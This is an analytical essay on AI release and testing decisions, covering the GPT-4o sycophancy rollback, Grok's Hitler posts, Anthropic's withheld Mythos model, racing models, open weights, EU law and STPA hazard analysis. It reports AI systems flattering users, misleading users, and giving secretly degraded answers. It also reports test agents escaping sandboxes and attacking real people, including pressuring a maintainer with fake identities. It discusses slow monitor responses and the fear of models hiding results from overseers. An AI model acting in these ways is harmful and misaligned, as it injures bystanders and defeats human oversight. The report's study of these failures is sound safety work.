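The new version of GPT-4o did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were studying related problems, yet nobody had added a test for it to the launch process or told the hands-on testers to look for it. Managers released the new version because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

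This release was misguided, because OpenAI could have found out beforehand that the update was not ready. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's own Model Spec had a section against sycophancy. Staff could easily have tested for it, for example by showing the model the same bad business plan twice, once as the user's own idea and once as a stranger's, and comparing its assessments.

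A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval, and the A/B test also measured approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

A trial can be too small to detect rare harms. If a hypothetical update caused a mental health crisis in one in 100,000 users each week, a trial with 50,000 users would produce an average of one case every two weeks, while a launch to 500 million users would produce about 5,000 cases a week. A thumbs-up button would not record a case even if one occurred during the trial.

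OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, ask volunteers to try some updates early, and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when a model's metrics look good. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, reportedly because the model misled users, which suggests that the promise had some effect.

### Grok's bad night and the contract that followed

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought back a set of outdated instructions. These described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and directed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so its replies to hateful posts were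 often hateful. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

xAI had also edited Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, the new text told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI blamed the outdated lines, and outsiders can't tell how much each set contributed. On either account, though, a few sentences of text did much of the damage. Anyone can edit a sentence in a minute, and a safety framework that applies when a company trains a more capable model would not have required any test.

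xAI had already had a warning. In May 2025 somebody made an unauthorised change to the instructions, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball. xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the instructions without review. In July, either the reviewers approved the text or the software change went around them.

The next day xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser to xAI, who said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. It had not published the results. Users soon found that Grok 4 searched the internet when asked for its surname and answered "MechaHitler", and that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own. A few days of ordinary conversation with the model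 would probably have revealed both problems.

On 14 July, six days after the Hitler posts, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced contracts with xAI and three rivals to develop AI agents for military work (CDAO, 2025). The announcement did not mention the posts. xAI's contract set a $200 million ceiling on future spending and did not put Grok into service immediately, so officials could argue that testing would come later.

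By March 2026 xAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon to put Grok on classified systems. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth citing press reports that a National Security Agency review had found security concerns with Grok that other models didn't raise. According to the same reports, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety and resigned partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through any test and evaluation at all. Because the review is classified and she relied on press accounts of it, outsiders can't judge how serious the concerns were. But the Pentagon could have answered her question about testing by listing any tests it had done.

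A public failure is easily obtained evidence of how carefully a supplier releases its products. A buyer who looks only at what the model can do will ignore that evidence, and the Pentagon's order to deploy new models within 30 days of their release leaves little time to collect more.

### Late reports and shorter tests

Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their system cards. Several leading companies promised the White House in July 2023 to report on major new models, and xAI joined a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

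When a company publishes its risk report after launching a model, outsiders can't object before the launch, and whoever writes the report knows that the company has already decided the model was safe enough. The tests weren't necessarily late too, since staff may have finished them all before launch and needed another two weeks to write them up.

According to reports in the spring of 2025, OpenAI had also cut its safety reviews considerably since the release of GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, an OpenAI safety manager, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", The Decoder reported. His argument was reasonable, because a computer can run thousands of prompts overnight and staff can repeat the tests for every version. But in the GPT-4o launch later that spring, human testers found a problem that the automated tests missed. If a shorter schedule keeps the automated tests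 but cuts the time people spend testing the model, it weakens the check that came closest to working.

### A model held back

Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and decided not to sell it to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Criminals could have used the same skill, so Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

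According to a footnote, Anthropic's decision to withhold the release "does not stem from" its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for hacking. The company had concluded that catastrophic risks, as the policy defines them, remained low, so a reader relying on the policy alone would have predicted a launch. No rule would have stopped the company from reversing the decision a week later.

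Anthropic also admitted that its staff had found oversights late in the evaluation that could have led them to underestimate the model's abilities. A shorter evaluation might have ended before they found the oversights.

By June, according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and a restricted version, Claude Fable 5, to paying customers. The two were the same model, but filters on Fable 5 caught requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and either refused them or passed them to a weaker model. Holding the technology back until then gave Anthropic about two months to build safeguards and gave its partners time to repair software.

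At first, one of Anthropic's safeguards had Fable 5 give deliberately worse answers to questions about building advanced AI without telling the user. A researcher could have spent days following advice without knowing that it had been degraded. After strong criticism, Anthropic kept the restriction but began notifying users. The safeguard was meant to prevent one kind of misuse, but it also misled legitimate customers, so assessors should examine safeguards as well as the model.

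Some observers suspect that Anthropic used the restriction as advertising. Announcing a model too powerful to release probably did help sales. The restriction also cost Anthropic several weeks of revenue from its best product, and criminals did not get the model during that time, whatever the motive.

### What these cases can't show

OpenAI said that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the withdrawn update was one of them, the company had to reverse one in five. But with one failure in five trials, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The five updates are therefore almost no help in predicting whether OpenAI will have to reverse the next one, and even less help in predicting reversals at other companies.

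The known cases are also unrepresentative. Chatbots' flattery of users and praise for Hitler were easy to screenshot and post, so the public learned of them within hours. A release might never be reversed if the model gave slightly worse medical advice to women, or if a police force used it against protesters. Companies that monitor their products closely will find more faults and reverse more releases than careless ones, so a low number of reversals could indicate poor monitoring.

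Decisions to hold back a release are also hard to count. Anthropic published a system card for a model it wasn't selling, and said it had never done so before, but a company that delays a launch by a month to fix a fault usually tells nobody. Estimating how often developers release too early would require a list of all their launches, the test results managers saw beforehand, and a record of the faults that emerged afterwards. Companies currently keep most of this information private.

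### Five careful developers and one mistake

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that even careful people can release something prematurely. They considered a group whose members all want to do good and can each take some action alone. In one of their examples, a team of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. If each scientist judges independently and any one of them can publish, the scientist most optimistic about publication in effect makes the decision.

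Suppose five developers can each build a harmful system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. The risk rises with the number of developers even if each is just as careful as before.

| Developers | Chance of release if any one can release | Chance of release if a majority must agree |
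|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |

A developer about to release something that four competent rivals have decided to withhold should doubt its own judgment. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, defer to the group, or at least ask why nobody else has acted.

The 41% figure assumes that the five developers make errors independently. If they all rely on the same benchmark and it misses a risk, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of release falls back towards 10%. But comparing their assessments won't expose the mistake either. A majority rule can also block a useful release that one well-informed developer has judged correctly, and rivals voting on one another's products would have an obvious motive to vote no.

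The unilateralist's curse applies best to dangers that any one developer can impose on everyone, such as by publishing a model that helps people make a virus. It doesn't explain the GPT-4o update, where a single company was deciding about its own product and was optimistic because of its own data.

### Racing when nobody wants a disaster

Competition can also push careful developers towards early release. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team equally.

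A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. To overtake, the trailing team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so it can expect a little less than s − Δ from winning. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). It will stay behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that the leader can afford this much safety and no more:

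s = Δ / e (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Two evenly matched teams choose a safety level of zero, although neither wants a disaster. If enmity were only 0.1, a leader with a lead of 0.1 would choose full safety.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the chance of disaster. If two teams have total enmity and their capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows any capability, even its own. When both teams know both capabilities, the average chance is about 67%, because teams take more risks when they can see that the race is close. Rivals can see how close they are from published test scores, which is a real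 drawback of openness about capabilities. But the model leaves out customers, journalists and regulators, who need information to restrain developers.

The model also exaggerates by assuming a single race with a single winner, whereas companies launch new AI models every few weeks and lose customers when one misbehaves. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch doesn't mention competitors. Companies also sometimes pause work even when doing so hurts them. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The model is still useful for its prediction that the same company will behave more cautiously with a comfortable lead than without one.

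### Clauses about rivals

Some safety policies now let a developer adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it may do so if the rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune reported criticism of the clause.

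The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once a rival has released something dangerous, each further release adds comparatively little risk. For example, if the first careless release creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, four other companies might then relax their safeguards and each add 0.2 percentage points. Each could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to 1.8%. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its conditions are met.

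Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research.

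The policy now commits Anthropic to a delay in two situations, both involving models that can largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, and its own precautions are worse than theirs. In a close race with one careless rival, which seems the most likely case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. This fits the race model uncomfortably well, because the commitment is weaker when Anthropic's lead is small.

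If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument about rivals to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. When Anthropic does so and also judges the industry's total risk to be high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. OpenAI's clause requires an announcement but not this approval.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for one company considered alone, but every competitor can make the same argument and point to the others as the reason. Anthropic accepts that this is a collective problem and says outside bodies should eventually judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers.

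### Learning by releasing

Developers reply, with good reason, that some faults appear only in use. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said, "Our evals won't catch everything." No laboratory has hundreds of millions of testers who differ in mood and language and sometimes try unwise things. A company that releases a modest model, watches what happens and fixes the faults will learn more than one that works on a model in private for two years and then releases a far more powerful one.

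Gradual release limits harm only if it is slow enough for staff to notice problems before an update reaches everyone. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o rollout in about a day. Suppose a faulty update harms one user in 10,000 each week (an invented rate) and staff need a week to notice. A launch to 500 million people would harm 50,000 of them, while a launch to 1% of those people would harm 500. xAI's change to Grok seems to have had no gradual stage.

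Staff also have to check for the right problems during the early stage of a release. OpenAI first tried the update on a small group and found the results reassuring. The trial would have been more useful if staff had read a sample of the conversations, with users' permission, and checked whether the model was giving good advice.

Gradual release is least useful against harms that build up slowly and against people who plan their misuse. Emotional dependence may take months to develop, and the company may have replaced the model by then. A fraudster who finds a weakness in the first week has a good reason to hide it until everyone has access.

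Releasing a model and correcting it afterward uses people as test subjects. Unlike volunteers in a trial, most people who received flattering advice from OpenAI's model in April 2025 didn't know they were trying something unfinished, because OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. When a bank or an army uses a model, the harm can fall on people who never chose to take part. A developer may still be learning from a model's mistakes when the model reaches the Pentagon 30 days after launch.

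### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI and xAI could reverse their mistakes because the models ran on computers under their control. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up that control. Anyone can copy the weights and run the model privately, and the developer can't switch off the copies, repair them or see what people do with them. Users can also remove the model's refusals of dangerous requests with a little further training.

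Suppose a developer thinks its model has a probability p of containing a serious undiscovered fault that would do harm h each day people use it. The expected harm is p × h × T, where T is the number of days until the harm stops. For GPT-4o, T was about five days, from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback. If people kept using copies of a faulty open model for 1,000 days, T would be 200 times larger. If hosting a model and publishing its weights bring equal benefits, the developer should therefore require the probability of a fault to be 200 times lower before publishing the weights. A 10% chance that might be tolerable for a hosted chatbot would have to fall to 0.05% for an open model.

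Open weights have some benefits that hosted models lack. Outside researchers can examine the model, and hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to another company. Permanence is also an advantage for an army, because no supplier can withdraw the model during a war or change it without permission. If the army finds a fault, it can take its own copy out of service, but it can't do anything about its enemies' copies.

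Defenders of open release also argue that a new model adds little danger if equally capable ones are already public. This is often true, and it makes many open releases easy to justify. But the clauses about rivals rely on the same reasoning, and it is only as sound as the first developer's decision to publish. The unilateralist's curse is most severe here, because one optimistic developer can make the decision for everyone, permanently.

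A developer can reduce the risk of publishing a model's weights by first offering the model on its own computers for some months. Hosted use won't show what the model does once somebody has removed its safeguards, so staff have to remove them and test the result. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed an open model for more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". His staff trained versions of it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, concluded that these stayed below the company's High threshold, and published the weights that August.

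## Harm during testing and internal use

In 2025 OpenAI trained versions of its open model to be as dangerous as possible, and for a while those versions ran on the company's own computers. Developers test most new models without their usual refusals and let employees work with them, often well before customers can. An assessment tied to public release leaves out any harm a model might do before then. Such harm occurred in 2026, when several models attacked outside organisations while their developers or testers were still examining them.

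### METR's argument

The evaluator METR objected to this starting point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). The paper begins with cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger the customer, so it makes sense to test them before sale. A powerful AI model can also hurt people who never use it. Thieves could steal its weights, or employees could secretly use it for their own ends. AI agents could pursue goals that nobody gave them, even during training, by sabotaging research or copying themselves to outside computers.

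A company can end internal misuse of a model by switching it off, but once the weights exist, somebody can still steal them, even if training stops the same day. METR compared this with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before they have a product.

METR wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous abilities before many employees use a model. It also asked them to monitor internal use, publish how they make these decisions, protect whistleblowers and continue testing models before release.

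A company could fairly argue that emotional dependence is a smaller risk in internal use, because its employees are few, known and easy to watch, and dependence does much damage only across a large public. The argument is weaker for agents, because internal versions often lack the public version's safeguards and have more access to company systems. The incidents of 2026 support METR's position on agents, but they are little evidence either way on theft or insider misuse, which a company might not notice or announce.

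Internal use can also affect later models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. A model that hid inconvenient results could mislead the people building its successor, who might not notice because the right answers to research questions aren't yet known. Some assessors now look at this directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for testing models as coding assistants inside an AI lab. METR has since tried to measure the danger of unreleased models that only company staff use, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

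### A British test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise for AI agents 122 times on a simulated network, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

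AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off the filters against hacking, to learn what a capable attacker could do with it. The assessment was about misuse by outsiders, but the danger came from a model working for a legitimate tester. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped everything within an hour.

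Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, but this isn't a reliable failure rate. Most of the actions were part of one line of activity, and some agents reused what an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules.

In a follow-up published on 23 October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the situation and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, and the model attacked even when it had agreed that doing so would be harmful.

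Anthropic published its own assessment the same day. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports the main result, that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays started partway through the original run, so the 83% figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary session would go wrong. The gap between models is more informative, because it suggests that the permissive test conditions were only part of the cause. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once. That may be true, but AISI was running the test on its own systems, not Anthropic's.

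Anthropic had already reported three other incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models broke into real computer systems after an error in an outside firm's test environment gave the models internet access. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. When one organisation builds a model and another tests it, each can easily assume that the other has checked that the test environment is isolated.

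### OpenAI's September pause

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the company then tightened its network. On 20 September, a research model in training still found a gap and sent about 20 questions to another company's chatbot. Nobody appears to have been hurt, but OpenAI admitted that its safety case for the training had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*).

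OpenAI's safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, but it covered the response to an alert less thoroughly than detection. Monitoring raised an alert, and a reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes, according to The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (2026). But the run did not stop automatically, and staff took more than two hours to stop it by hand.

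OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, and abandoned training of the model involved. It has since built a central control that cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order, so a slow decision could still leave a model running for hours.

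During the pause, OpenAI also had AI agents attack its training systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. In its November account of frontier risk, OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using a stored copy of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI hasn't described those safeguards.

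### Reviews before staff use

OpenAI's new safety review takes place before staff use a model. This goes further than its 2025 framework, which required safeguards that early only at the Critical threshold. The timing makes sense because once employees have the model, they can let it use the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so OpenAI has to rely less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's own behaviour.

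Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. A 24-hour review can catch obvious faults and gives someone a chance to refuse wider access, but it can't catch a failure that first appears on the third day of a task. The company therefore still has to widen access in steps and keep monitoring the model.

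State laws in the US have started to cover internal use as well. Transformer describes three of them.

| Law | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and the largest report on it regularly to a state office | No minimum standard, and the reports are private |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nearly the same description | No minimum standard unless the regulator adds one |
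| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside audits from January 2028 | Auditors check whether the company follows its plan, not whether the plan is good |

These duties are mild. Mackenzie Arnold, an AI law specialist quoted in Transformer, thought the Hugging Face breach would not even count as a reportable incident under any of the three. Federal requirements are harder to judge because the White House and the companies were working on safety measures in secret, as Tucker (2026) reported in August in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

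### The European research exemption

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. This exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that accidentally escapes a simulation doesn't fit that description well.

Some lawyers think the EU AI Act covers only models already on sale, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told the press that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The official's interpretation would let the Commission penalise an escape but give developers no clear duty to assess the risk of one beforehand.

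Article 55 may offer a better basis for the Commission's case because it requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks that arise from *developing* them (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The companies could answer that the exemption would mean little if Article 55 covered every experiment. The Commission's case looks stronger for an unprotected version of a model that the company already sells in Europe than for a model it has never released.

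The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Such requests are legally binding, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. As of 4 December, it planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January but had not yet done so. Fines could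 reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Military experiments

Armed forces also test unfinished systems, sometimes with ordinary units, as the US Navy did with the drone boats that failed off California in 2025. The American hazard standard covers such tests better than most company policies cover the companies' own tests, because it requires officials to accept the risks before testing, before fielding, and again when the configuration or setting changes. A similar rule at AISI would have required a new decision about internet access when Mythos 5 replaced an older model.

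The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons skips early research but covers prototypes in operational use. An exercise in which a unit is only trying out a weapon falls between the two. The hazard standard should still apply unless the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board waives it, but there appears to be no published rule specifically for experiments with operational units. A unit could therefore keep a weapon in "experiments" for a long time, and someone would have to decide when that had become ordinary use.

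Militaries can limit harm to bystanders by testing in empty places. A navy can clear a stretch of sea before it tests a boat, and American aviation rules require test flights to take place over open water or sparsely populated land. No such place exists for an AI agent with an internet connection, so its testers have to build an isolated environment.

### What wider assessment costs

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security caused OpenAI significant costs and delays. Monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by an estimated 20%, so the same computers could do about a sixth less of that work. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, doubted whether one company acting alone should cut its data centres off from the internet, since research teams might have to move next to them, according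 to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The stored copy of the web seems to have made a less drastic separation workable.

Safety research suffers too, because testing how a model misbehaves often means letting it try. OpenAI limited the damage by moving safety work to its secured systems first. Outside testing fared worse, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the incidents and that AISI did not get to test a newer Claude model before release. Anthropic's caution is understandable, but outsiders will know less about that model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found in July that evaluators were already short of time and computing power. Requiring them to assess every internal experiment as well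 could leave them less time for the dangerous ones.

Matching the assessment to what the model can reach would take less work. Researchers who study a model's weights on an isolated computer need little more than protection against theft. An agent that can run code on the open internet warrants a new review each time the model changes, and one day of review before two months of use would take less than 2% of the time. AISI has moved in this direction by requiring its evaluators to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

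## Proposals for a wider assessment

AISI tightened its rules on internet access after its agents had attacked strangers. Engineers, legislators and AI companies have proposed procedures that should expose such dangers earlier, and some of these would also cover harms that current assessments leave out. Few of the procedures are supported by measured results.

### Starting from the loss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that grew out of work by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, in the early 2000s. In most older methods, analysts ask how each part could fail, estimate how often, and combine the answers. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that this misses accidents in which nothing fails. In one of their cases, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's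 way, so the software fired a better-placed missile, as its designers intended, but that missile was live.

An STPA team first names the losses that nobody would accept. It then draws a diagram of which people and machines control which others, with arrows for orders going down and reports coming back. For each order, the team considers how someone might cause harm by not giving it, giving it in the wrong situation, giving it at the wrong time, or letting it last too long or end too soon. The team then works out why that might happen and writes a requirement to prevent it.

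The table works through an invented case in which a headquarters uses software that ranks people as possible militants and proposes strikes, and an officer approves or rejects each strike. The loss is the death of a civilian.

| How an order could be unsafe | Example | Possible cause | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gives it when it is harmful | The officer approves a strike on a civilian | The screen shows a score but not the evidence or its age | The screen shows the source and date of the evidence before the officer can approve |
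| Nobody gives it | Nobody cancels the strike when children enter the house | The drone crew sees the children but can't reach the officer | The drone crew can cancel a strike without asking |
| Someone gives it at the wrong time | The officer approves before an analyst has confirmed who the man is | The software queues names while checks are still under way | The software holds each name until the analyst has finished |
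| It lasts too long | Monday's approval still allows a strike on Friday | Approvals have no end date | Each approval lapses after 12 hours |

None of these requirements makes the software more accurate. An engineer scoring the hazard in the usual way would probably start with how often the software picks the wrong person, and might never ask how long an approval lasts.

The cause may also lie further up the diagram. Perhaps the officer approves bad strikes because there is no time to read the evidence. If a careful check takes ten minutes (another invented figure), the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran would take 167 hours to check, or eight hours each for 21 officers. With only seven officers, each target would get a little over three minutes. In that case, the unsafe order is the commander's demand for 1,000 targets, and the new requirement is that the software stop proposing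 targets when the queue is longer than the officers on duty can check.

Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* reports that some observers argue an order to strike as many targets in Gaza as possible, as fast as possible, left people less able to consider all the evidence. Those people may then have treated the software's choice as reason enough to attack. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* makes the related point that a person formally authorises the force after the software has framed the decision.

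STPA could even cover misuse by the owner. A commander who adds a political opponent to the list is giving an unsafe order, whatever the motive. A team could require that an inspector outside the chain of command receive a record of every name added by hand. But the team has to be willing to treat its own commander as a possible source of harm, which may be difficult if the commander is paying for the analysis.

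In an example from the US Army aviation safety office's training material, which Mutuel presented, the people whose losses count include noncombatants as well as commanders and aircrew. This is wider than the usual hazard scoring. But noncombatants don't attend the meetings, so someone in the Army has to decide what they would say.

### How STPA has worked in practice

The US Missile Defense Agency used a version of STPA in the 2000s to assess a national defence system assembled from radars, ships and interceptors that separate programmes had built. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) illustrates the method with a fictional interceptor, where the hazard is an accidental launch. The fire-control computer should enable a launch only if it is tracking an active target, and operators choose the rules for when a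 target stops being active. If an operator switches off all those rules, old targets stay active forever, and one mistaken command could enable a launch with nothing to shoot at, even though no component has failed.

Pereira and his colleagues also answered the objection that a wider analysis would never end. An STPA team is finished when it has examined every order in the diagram, and a diagram with 30 orders produces a long but finite list of 120 questions. However, the list is finite only because someone has decided where the diagram stops, and leaving out the commander would make it shorter. The problem of scope therefore remains, but it is easier to spot in a diagram, because a reader can see that the officer receives orders from nobody.

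Google has applied STPA to its own software. An account published by USENIX, a computing association, describes a program that cut the computing quota of services that seemed not to need it. In 2021 the program received a wrong measurement and scheduled a large cut to a critical service. Engineers had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could object, but no one was warned, and the cut caused a significant outage. Google's STPA teams have since found hundreds of ways that its systems could go wrong, and each analysis takes "engineer-weeks" of work.

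Spreading the method has proved harder than using it. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop came. Most people who attended workshops enjoyed them but didn't try the method on their own systems.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. This is encouraging, but they are promoting the method, and finding more possible causes does not necessarily prevent more accidents. The Army had more modest results. Its trial on a future aircraft exposed missing connections between systems and produced new test cases, but Mutuel concluded that such methods are "not a complete solution" for AI.

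STPA has been applied to AI developers more recently. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts it to AI products and treats executives, product managers and regulators as people whose decisions shape the system. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that lets AI agents write its internal code. They worked from published safety frameworks, laws and other public documents, and found about 50 gaps or unanswered questions. For example, the documents named someone who could widen a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could narrow it or order a pause.

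Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have filled these gaps in private. But they also warned in June that slow intervention can make a sound safeguard useless, and three months later OpenAI was slow to respond to its September alarm. One incident doesn't validate a list of 50 items, but it does suggest that the list contains real weaknesses.

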